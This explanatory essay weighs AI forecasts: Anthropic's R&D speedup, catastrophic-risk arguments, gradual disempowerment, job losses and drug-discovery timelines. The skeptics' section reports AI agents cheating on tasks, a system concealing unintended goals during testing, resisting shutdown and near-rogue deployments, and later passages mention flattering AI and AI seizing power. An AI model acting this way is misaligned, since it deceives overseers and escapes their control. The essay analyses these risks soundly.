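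Staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. Overall progress could still be only twice as fast. If AI speeds up a share f of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes 1 / (1 - f + f/12) times as fast, which equals 2 when f is about 55%. Even an infinitely fast AI could then raise the total speedup only to 2.2, because the other 45% would take as long as before. Further acceleration depends on whether AI can also speed up the rest, such as choosing experiments and waiting for their results. Self-reported productivity is also hard to interpret, as METR acknowledges.

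METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it revised its view several times as more data arrived. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), notes that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions on its own. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. For that to happen, AI would have to take over the hardest decisions on the same trend as the easier tasks, and nobody has yet shown that it will.

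McCandlish said that publishing the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could help other companies go faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

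Forecasters have underestimated progress on related skills. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, but that was only five of 15 problems, so the surprise was smaller than it sounds.

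Delays do more harm when AI progresses faster. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. If AI progresses at twice its old pace, as much changes in seven months as used to change in 14. At ten times the old pace, almost six years' worth of change would happen in that time, and a company could have replaced the faulty model several times before anyone noticed the fault.

### The skeptics' case

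A skeptic can accept nearly all of this evidence and still think a catastrophe unlikely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system that badly misreads people's wishes would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix such faults, since agents that cheat make bad products.

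Developers do find and correct failures in their models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared during limited internal use of a model for long tasks and that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests. Governments can also intervene. On June 12, 2026, the US suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

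A catastrophe would require several more things. An AI system's unintended goals would have to last, but in Vaid's experiments an accepted cheat had little further influence once a fresh agent took over. The system would have to conceal those goals during testing and gain enough computers, money or weapons to survive a determined attempt to shut it down. It would also need a reason to cause harm on an enormous scale. METR says some incidents approached what an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue deployment, a copy that runs without permission. But keeping one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down looked well beyond the agents' abilities.

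The usual reply is that these facts concern current models, and correction has to keep working as models improve. Suppose each new generation has a 1% chance of containing a catastrophic fault that nobody catches. With two generations a year, the risk over a decade is 1 - 0.99^20, or about 18%. If AI-driven research raises the pace to six a year, the risk is 1 - 0.99^60, or about 45%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a good record with the first few generations is only limited reassurance.

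The result is very different if developers learn from their mistakes. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each generation, the total risk stays below 10% however many generations follow. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether safety methods improve faster than the models become dangerous. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, but every leading model that the UK's AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat.

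## Lost jobs, concentrated power and weakened democracy

AI could also leave people with less control even if no AI system broke a rule. Companies might replace a few more workers each year while governments gradually need their citizens less. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel rated power centralization almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, although it could happen without a single disaster.

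### Harm without an event

Most forecasts of AI disasters cover single events, so they miss losses that build up slowly. Suppose AI keeps 1.5 million people out of jobs that pay $70,000 a year, and they find no other work. They would lose $105 billion in pay every year. That is more than LEAP's threshold for a major harm event, but the loss wouldn't count because no single event caused it.

Slow harms also have no clear endpoint. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic means of regaining it. People could remain numerous and prosperous while this happened. Nobody could confirm in 2036 that the loss was permanent, and people would disagree about which forms of influence matter.

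Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by predicting something measurable, such as the share of adults in the labor force in 2050 or the number of authoritarian states in 2040. Anyone can check these forecasts later, though each covers only a small part of the harm.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions need human work to function. The second reason may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

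In the US, wages equal about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because employers need their work. If AI does the same work for less, a company that keeps its human staff will lose customers to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, most people will have less influence over what the economy produces.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and everyday cooperation. They expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing recruits. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relies on taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so has less reason to listen to its citizens.

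*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, takes the comparison with oil-rich countries too far when it says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi and Omani citizens are fairly well off but have little say in government. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so strong institutions can apparently survive a government's new source of income. But Norway still needs its people's work, so it only partly tests whether democracy would survive AI replacing workers.

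The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on the government far more than it depends on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of that profit lobbying against limits. Culture might also offer less protection. Ideas that ruin their followers have tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without human followers.

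Kulveit and colleagues think that this could end in human extinction and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually give up control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, though no model or survey supports a number that high. He thinks the loss of control would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040.

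### Would everyone lose power?

People would still own property even if nobody needed their work. The blog post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages.

This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its income, but it gives most individuals little reassurance. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expects the richest tenth of US households to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. If all income came from wealth and followed the same distribution, households in that tenth would average 36 times the income of other households, before taxes and benefits.

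Owners can lose their position too. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, told Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. Because both groups lost out to other people, their history suggests that today's shareholders could be pushed aside but is much weaker evidence that all humans could be.

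The blog post therefore predicts that power will end up with a small group. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most. If their AI systems gave them honest advice, they would see their loss of power coming and could agree to prevent it. The author guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what its developers intend is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with unintended goals.

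The post also describes how the author could be wrong. About 20 leading companies in several rival blocs might compete to sell AI that flatters its users, and people might come to prefer systems that play down what they are losing. This requires AI that is good enough to trust with most decisions but doesn't fully serve people's interests. The author doubts that this would last, because AI researchers working at high speed would probably either fix the fault or turn out to be hiding something worse.

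Slow change should also give people time to react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out organized resistance. This omission is serious because people who lose their jobs can still vote as long as elections work. Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before it arrives. A gradual, uncontested loss of power therefore looks less likely than a struggle over who controls AI, which some people would win.

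### Forecasts of lost jobs

Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It is now about 62% and will probably fall as the population ages. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline, or 10 million lost jobs. If that loss is spread evenly, about 4 million jobs will be gone by 2036. When they don't assume a particular pace of AI progress, the economists expect only a small decline that aging can explain. They disagree more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

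Other forecasts range more widely. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects net job losses of less than 2–4% over five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). Displaced workers may find other jobs, so this figure can't be compared directly with the other two.

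How quickly jobs disappear matters a great deal for displaced workers. Suppose each of the 15 million needs six months to find a new job. If the losses are spread over ten years, about 750,000 extra people are out of work at any time, which adds 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If all the losses occur within two years, they add 2.2 points, and finding new work would probably take longer than six months. Goldman warns that a recession could cause such rapid losses, because companies tend to automate when they need to cut costs.

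### What the US data show

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0%. According to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026), new claims for unemployment benefits were the lowest in more than 57 years, and employers had 7.7 million openings in October. Because of retirements and the government's immigration crackdown, the economy needs only zero to 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, down from more than 150,000 in 2024. One month's loss of 6,000 jobs is therefore almost no evidence of how AI is affecting employment.

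The participation rate was 61.8%, and the labor force had shrunk by about a million people in a year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). Karger's economists expect a change in this direction, but the official data don't show why people left.

Layoffs show little sign of an AI shock. Goldman counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in October 2026, the fewest since mid-2024, according to Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026). The monthly average attributed to AI is about 0.3% of that total.

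Companies' explanations are also unreliable. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Changes in AI's abilities can't explain such large swings. One company may tell investors that it is cutting jobs because of AI rather than weak sales, while another may hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity. The counts also include announced cuts that may never happen and miss jobs that companies stop filling.

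AI probably matters most in those unfilled jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the US, 1.5 million fewer than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. The report says companies mostly never hired the missing workers. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job postings for beginners was 3–8% below its recent average, while it hardly changed across the economy.

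There would be no gap if the trend line assumed that white-collar employment would grow about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019. White-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, which is too early for AI to have caused the first part of the decline. The report itself lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

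Studies of young workers have similarly mixed results. Karger and colleagues cite research that found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline but found no link to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. All4Ed (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study that attributes the shrinking job advantage of young US graduates to a decline in their chances of finding work, a trend that began decades before generative AI.

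Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes a survey of more than 8,000 employers by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It found that 11% of companies that use AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of those that don't. Only 9% of the AI users that made cuts, or about 1% of all AI users, said AI had played a major part. The comparison could understate AI's effect on jobs if growing companies adopt AI sooner, or if companies without AI cut jobs because they are losing business to those that use it.

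AI may not have spread far enough yet to have a clear effect on overall employment. In another OECD survey, fewer than 10% of people used AI for work every day, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026). The effect is easier to see in a few occupations, such as call center work, where US employment is 39% below its trend.

Goldman has estimated that AI lowers US job growth by about 16,000 a month, net of the jobs it helps create. At that rate, the country would have about 1.9 million fewer jobs after ten years, just under half the 4 million that the economists' rapid-progress forecast implies for 2036. The data are consistent with a small effect on hiring, mostly of entry-level workers, but don't show whether that effect will grow.

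### Holding power with fewer supporters

A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs police officers, soldiers and officials to go along. Any of them can refuse, and soldiers recruited from the public may be unwilling to fire on their fellow citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. It could also watch far more people than human agents can, and identify the organizers of a protest before it starts.

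Replacing commanders with AI systems could make a coup much easier, even if nobody becomes more loyal to the ruler. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each with a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or 12%. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or 59%. These numbers are invented, and real commanders influence one another, so one refusal can lead to many.

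A company's leaders also depend on people who can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. If AI did most of the work, a few executives could run a very large business without many of them. They could use its profits to influence elections, or give their own side better AI than anyone else can buy. A company would still need chips, electricity and the protection of the law, so a determined government could stop it. The greater danger is probably an alliance between the company and the government, which would then have little reason to intervene.

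Developers could train AI systems to refuse clearly illegal orders, much as armies train soldiers to. That would restore some of the protection, as long as whoever controls the systems can't secretly retrain them. AI could also help journalists and opposition parties, but mainly in countries where they can still work freely.

### The forecast for eight democracies

LEAP's question about democracy uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which currently classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, when forecasts assume nothing about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster expect about as many authoritarian states in 2040 as today. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance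 that at least two of the eight become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three do.

The two forecasts are compatible because most people consider the rapid scenario unlikely. Karger's economists gave it a 14% chance, so it would add only about 3.5 percentage points (0.14 × 25%) to the overall probability of two such changes.

Still, 25% is very high for this question. The index scores countries from 0 to 10 and classifies them as authoritarian only at 4 or below. Turkey, where the government has jailed leading opponents, was still just above that line in the 2024 index. A country could therefore lose much of its democracy without counting as authoritarian.

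The panel's two answers also have an odd implication. If each of the eight countries had an independent 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of at least two doing so would be 25% and the chance of at least three about 6%, close to what the experts said. But the chance of at least one would then be 64%. If the risks were linked, for example by surveillance technology that spread to all eight countries, the chance of at least one could be much lower, but the chance of at least three would probably be closer to the chance of at least two. Probably few of the experts worked this through. Their answers show concern about democracy in a world of rapid AI progress, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

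### Early signs and rival causes

Each of these processes should show up in measurements well before it becomes a disaster, but other causes can move the same measurements:

| Process | Early signs | Rival causes to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Companies that adopt AI hire fewer beginners than similar companies that don't; participation falls among people aged 25 to 54 | Interest rates, pandemic over-hiring, immigration policy, work moved abroad |
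| Institutions need people less | Wages make up less of the economy and of tax revenue; AI makes more large spending decisions without human approval | Aging, monopolies, changes in tax law |
| Fewer people can hold power | AI takes over police and military tasks in which people could refuse orders; few owners control most computing power | War, polarization, corruption, democratic decline that began before modern AI |

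Labor force participation among people aged 25 to 54 is more useful than the overall rate because it leaves out most students and retirees. To study companies, researchers need each company's hiring records from before and after it adopted AI. With data from only one point in time, they can't separate AI's effect from the effect of whatever led the company to adopt it.

Political influence is harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complicated laws are, as a sign of whether people can still understand them, but laws were getting longer well before AI could write them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, such as distorted beliefs or value judgments that aren't really the user's own. It doesn't treat following an AI's advice as harmful in itself. Tracking these signs could reveal a growing dependence on AI early,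 but it wouldn't show whether governments had stopped listening to their citizens.

The share of the economy that goes to wages may be the best warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed around 60% in the US for more than a century, through electrification, two world wars and the spread of computers. A lasting drop of several points, largest in the industries that use the most AI, would be much stronger evidence than anything in the 2026 jobs data.

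## How optimistic forecasts are built

Optimistic forecasts deserve the same scrutiny as the warnings. In the best-known one, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He has also warned that AI could help ordinary people make biological weapons.

Financial Express' *‘AI could make humans live up to 150 years’* lists what he expects from this. Doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and most inherited ones, cancer deaths would fall by at least 95%, and people might live to about 150. He notes that average life expectancy roughly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so doubling it again would be "on trend". This extrapolation is weak because much of the earlier gain came from preventing childhood deaths, which can't provide the same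 gain again, while living to 150 would require slowing aging itself.

The five to ten years of Amodei's compressed century begin when "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, can direct laboratory equipment, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such AI was likely if current trends continued for another year or two. That would put its arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the end of the compressed century between 2032 and 2038. Even on this schedule, some of the benefits could come after 2036.

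### Where the factor of ten comes from

Amodei thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursive many at once. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

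This is good evidence that talent speeds up biology, but it doesn't establish a factor of ten. The same people may keep succeeding partly because success brings them money and good students. Missing data, as well as a lack of insight, delayed CRISPR. Biologists worked out its natural purpose in 2005, when databases held enough virus genomes for them to recognize viral DNA in it. If the true factor were three, a decade would bring 30 years of progress, which would still be remarkable but would cure far fewer diseases.

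Amodei grants that experiments take time and that some have to follow others, so he doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, the science writer Niko McCarty thinks these limits matter sooner. He notes that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. Hundreds of genes in *E. coli*, the best-studied microbe, still have unknown functions. The price of synthetic DNA fell 200-fold in about 25 years but has not fallen since 2020. One laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its experiment, and a robot that could not see the oily residue would have missed it.

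McCarty proposes faster experiments and better measurements, which AI could help develop, so his objection applies most to the early years. Other critics think Amodei is too cautious because he assumes that AI won't become far more intelligent than the best humans during those years. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks extra intelligence brings diminishing returns when experiments are slow.

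### If everything goes right

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes what could happen "if everything goes right", so it is a scenario rather than a forecast. Amodei gives no probability that everything will. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) explains that the earlier essay was about a civilization that had already dealt with the risks, whereas the new one is about getting there. The dangers it covers include AI systems that seize power, dictators who use AI for repression, and individuals who make biological weapons, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. The two essays are compatible because the earlier one assumes these disasters are avoided.

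Amodei also has a financial interest in how people see AI. He wrote in 2024 that he had said little about its benefits partly to avoid sounding like a propagandist. Infobae's *Las cambiantes explicaciones sobre la IA del director ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) describes how his views on regulation shifted with the political climate as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. This is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

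An optimistic scenario also depends on a chain of steps. Powerful AI has to arrive soon, people have to keep it under control, it has to multiply discoveries, the trial system has to cope with them, and patients have to receive the treatments. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the whole chain has a 33% chance (0.8^5). But most of the steps can partly succeed. If discoveries speed up threefold instead of tenfold, or if new drugs reach only rich countries, many people still benefit. Control is the exception, because losing it could wipe out all the other gains. Multiplying the chances therefore understates the chance of large benefits, though it is a fair guide to the chance that everything Amodei describes will happen.

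He is most confident about medicine and less confident about economic growth, which depends more on human decisions. He calls growth of 20% a year in developing countries a "dream scenario". He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favor peace or democracy.

### What the LEAP panel expects

LEAP's members answered questions about AI's benefits between June 16 and July 7, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median expert forecasts:

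| Outcome | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The AI in the rapid scenario is close to Amodei's powerful AI, but the panel expects far less from it. US life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years to 2023. Over the next 77 years, the experts expect it to rise by 16 years with rapid progress and by six with slow progress. The median expert seems to think that even very capable AI would raise life expectancy only slightly faster than it rose before.

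There is good reason to expect slower gains in life expectancy. Saving a child adds decades of life, but people who survive one disease of old age soon face another. A treatment that slowed aging would change this, but the median expert apparently doesn't expect one to have much effect this century. The experts also expected people with high incomes to gain more.

The forecast for the three infectious diseases is more optimistic. It implies about 1.1 million fewer deaths in 2050 if AI advances rapidly than if progress stays slow. The difference in 2036 would be smaller. If deaths followed the slow path until 2030 and then fell by a constant percentage each year to 500,000 in 2050, there would be about 1.4 million in 2036, compared with 2.0 million on the slow path.

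Many forecasters doubted that new drugs would account for much of this improvement soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting existing drugs. Tuberculosis is curable but killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world’s deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026). Of the 10.7 million people who fell ill that year, health services detected only 8.3 million. AI can help without new drugs, and health workers in more than 22 countries already use it to check chest X-rays where there are few radiologists. But a patient with a suspicious X-ray needs a further test and, if that is positive, treatment, so the software helps only where clinics can provide both.

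### Richer but no happier

If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the forecast for 2050 is close to 6%, about their rate in the 2000s. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and deprive poor ones of their usual route out of poverty.

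Karger and colleagues found more modest expectations for US economic growth. Without any assumption about AI, the median forecast in each of their five groups was 2.5% a year, higher than the 1.7–2.0% in typical official and private forecasts. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects 3.5% by 2050, and experts in general expect around 4%. The US grew about that fast after the Second World War.

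Expecting faster AI progress would not change the economists' overall growth forecast much. They gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If growth is 3.5% in that scenario and 2.5% on average, it must be about 2.3% in the other scenarios. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28% would raise the average to only about 2.7%. This rough calculation fits the economists' disagreement, which is mostly about AI's effects rather than its timing.

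Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while OECD researchers estimate 0.4 to 1.3 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's figure would make the economy about 0.7% larger, and the highest OECD estimate would make it 14% larger. Anton Korinek has modeled a world after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year, a fivefold increase in a decade, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Growth this fast generally requires AI to automate research as well as production, so that new ideas create more resources for finding further ideas.

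Some benefits hardly appear in these figures, because people pay much less for chatbots than they would be willing to pay. LEAP's experts predicted that American users would want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. They expect this to reach $1,500 a month in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. Most users would probably accept much less, because a minority of heavy users who would demand very large sums raises the average.

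The panel doesn't expect people to feel much better about their lives. In the Gallup World Poll, people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the global average was 5.44 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 to 5.6, whatever happens with AI. Forecasters noted that neither the financial crisis nor COVID-19 had moved the average much, and some worried about a "crisis in human purpose". Amodei expects people to find meaning mainly in relationships rather than paid work. The scale may also hide improvements, because people rate their lives against the best life they can imagine. If AI raises that standard, a better life can get the same score.

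### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Much of the gap between Amodei and the forecasters comes down to the parts of a process that AI can't speed up. Suppose a project takes T years, and AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast. The new duration is

T' = T[(1 - p) + p/s]

If AI speeds up 40% of a 12-year drug program tenfold, the program takes 12 × (0.6 + 0.4/10), or about 7.7 years. If AI did that 40% instantly, the program would still take 7.2 years. Any parts of Anthropic's research that AI can't speed up limit the overall speedup in the same way.

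Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, give typical figures for the drug industry:

| Stage | Typical time | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Research before human trials | 5.5 years | 35% |
| Phase 1, mainly a test of safety | 1.5 years | 54% |
| Phase 2, usually the first good evidence that a drug works | 2.5 years | 34% |
| Phase 3, large trials to confirm it | 2.5 years | 70% |
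| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% |

The research before human trials takes 5.5 of the 13.5 years, or 41%, so the invented 40% was close. If AI did this part ten times as fast, the total would fall to about 8.6 years, because the other eight years would not change. With those eight years still needed, a drug has to enter human trials by the end of 2028 to reach patients by the end of 2036. If powerful AI arrives between mid-2027 and mid-2028, it would have at most about 18 months to discover drugs that could reach patients by then.

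Amodei's timetable therefore depends on much faster trials. He assumes that a drug that works very well takes about one year from start to finish, and that getting it right takes "a few tries". A decade is long enough for several one-year attempts but only one eight-year attempt. Running many projects in parallel would produce more drugs, but the first would not arrive any sooner, and each project would still need hospitals and volunteers.

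AI could also help by choosing better drugs. According to the table, only about 12% of drugs that enter human trials reach patients (0.54 × 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91). Phase 2 is the main obstacle, because many drugs that work in animals don't work in people. If AI doubled the Phase 2 success rate to 68%, the same number of early trials would produce twice as many new medicines. Better selection might do more for patients than finding candidates faster.

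### Which parts of a trial could be shorter

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and smaller effects do take more people to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a simple trial needs about 16/d² people in each of two groups, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 requires about 800 people in total, while an effect of 0.4 requires about 200.

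If hospitals enroll 20 people a month and doctors follow each for a year, the larger trial takes 52 months and the smaller one 22. Making the drug twice as effective therefore saves two and a half years of recruitment but doesn't shorten the follow-up.

COVID-19 vaccines could be tested quickly because they had a large effect and the disease develops fast. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial had more than 43,000 participants, and within four months 170 of them had caught COVID-19, all but eight in the placebo group. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved such vaccines in about two months instead of nine. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia could not produce results that quickly, because people decline over years.

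For slow diseases, researchers can measure an early marker, such as a protein in the blood, instead of waiting for patients to get worse. Regulators already accept some markers, including the amount of virus in the blood of people with HIV. AI might find more, but a marker can improve while patients don't, so researchers have to run long studies to show that each one predicts what happens to patients.

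Safety limits how small a trial can be. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. An excellent drug for a deadly cancer can go on sale before anyone knows about such a risk, but a drug that healthy people would take for decades to slow aging needs a trial large enough to detect it first. This is a problem for Amodei's forecast, because the longest lifespans depend on drugs that slow aging.

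AI could probably save the most time in administrative work. It could find suitable patients in medical records, prepare documents for regulators, check data as they come in and shorten the gaps between phases. If such changes halved the eight years and AI also did the early research ten times as fast, a drug would take about 4.6 years. A drug started in 2028 could then reach patients by 2033. That would be a large improvement, though less than Amodei hopes for.

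### Results so far

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is the best test so far of AI drug discovery. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Insilico says this took about 18 months, and that the first human trial began within 30 months of the project's start, about half the usual time. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, people on the highest dose gained 98 milliliters of lung capacity on average over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. These results are promising, but each group had fewer than 20 people.

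The first patient in the Phase 3 trial received rentosertib on September 9, 2026, according to the company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if all goes well. Human volunteers first took the drug in late 2021, so getting from first dose to approval would take eight or nine years, compared with the industry's usual eight. AI shortened the laboratory work by about three years but has so far not shortened the clinical stages.

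The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, so evidence on success rates comes mostly from earlier stages. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) covers drugs that AI had helped to discover in various ways. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 (88%) had passed Phase 1, compared with the usual 54%, and four of ten had passed Phase 2. The high Phase 1 rate suggests that AI helps to design safer molecules. If the other rates stayed the same, it would raise the share of drugs that reach patients from 12% to 19%.

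The 40% Phase 2 success rate for AI-derived drugs is close to the usual 34%, and with only ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. So there is no good evidence yet that AI is better at choosing drugs that work, the ability that matters most for Amodei's forecast. But these drugs came from much older AI, and any drugs that 2026 models design will take years to get through the same trials.

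Evidence on basic discoveries arrives sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Together, the copies worked about 20,000 hours, as many as one full-time researcher works in ten years. Amodei expects AI to multiply discoveries of this kind.

But other scientists dispute how much of the credit belongs to AI. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the team there had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The company says it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations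 and that its biology team can't read them. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. CRISPR became important only when scientists learned to reprogram it, so finding a similar system is only a first step.

### Who sets the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how soon society benefits. In medicine, for example, some people claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the second group is right about the bottleneck but gives up too early. They want to find ways to speed up testing, such as replacing some experiments with computer simulations and reforming regulators.

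They give Amodei's compressed century as an example of the view that AI will sweep such obstacles aside. This is somewhat unfair, because he discusses trials, data and human limits at length. They really disagree with him about how fast those limits will give way. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people start to use AI decades after its invention where mistakes can kill. AI screening for tuberculosis has spread faster than that, but it only suggests who needs a further test, so its mistakes do less harm than a bad drug would.

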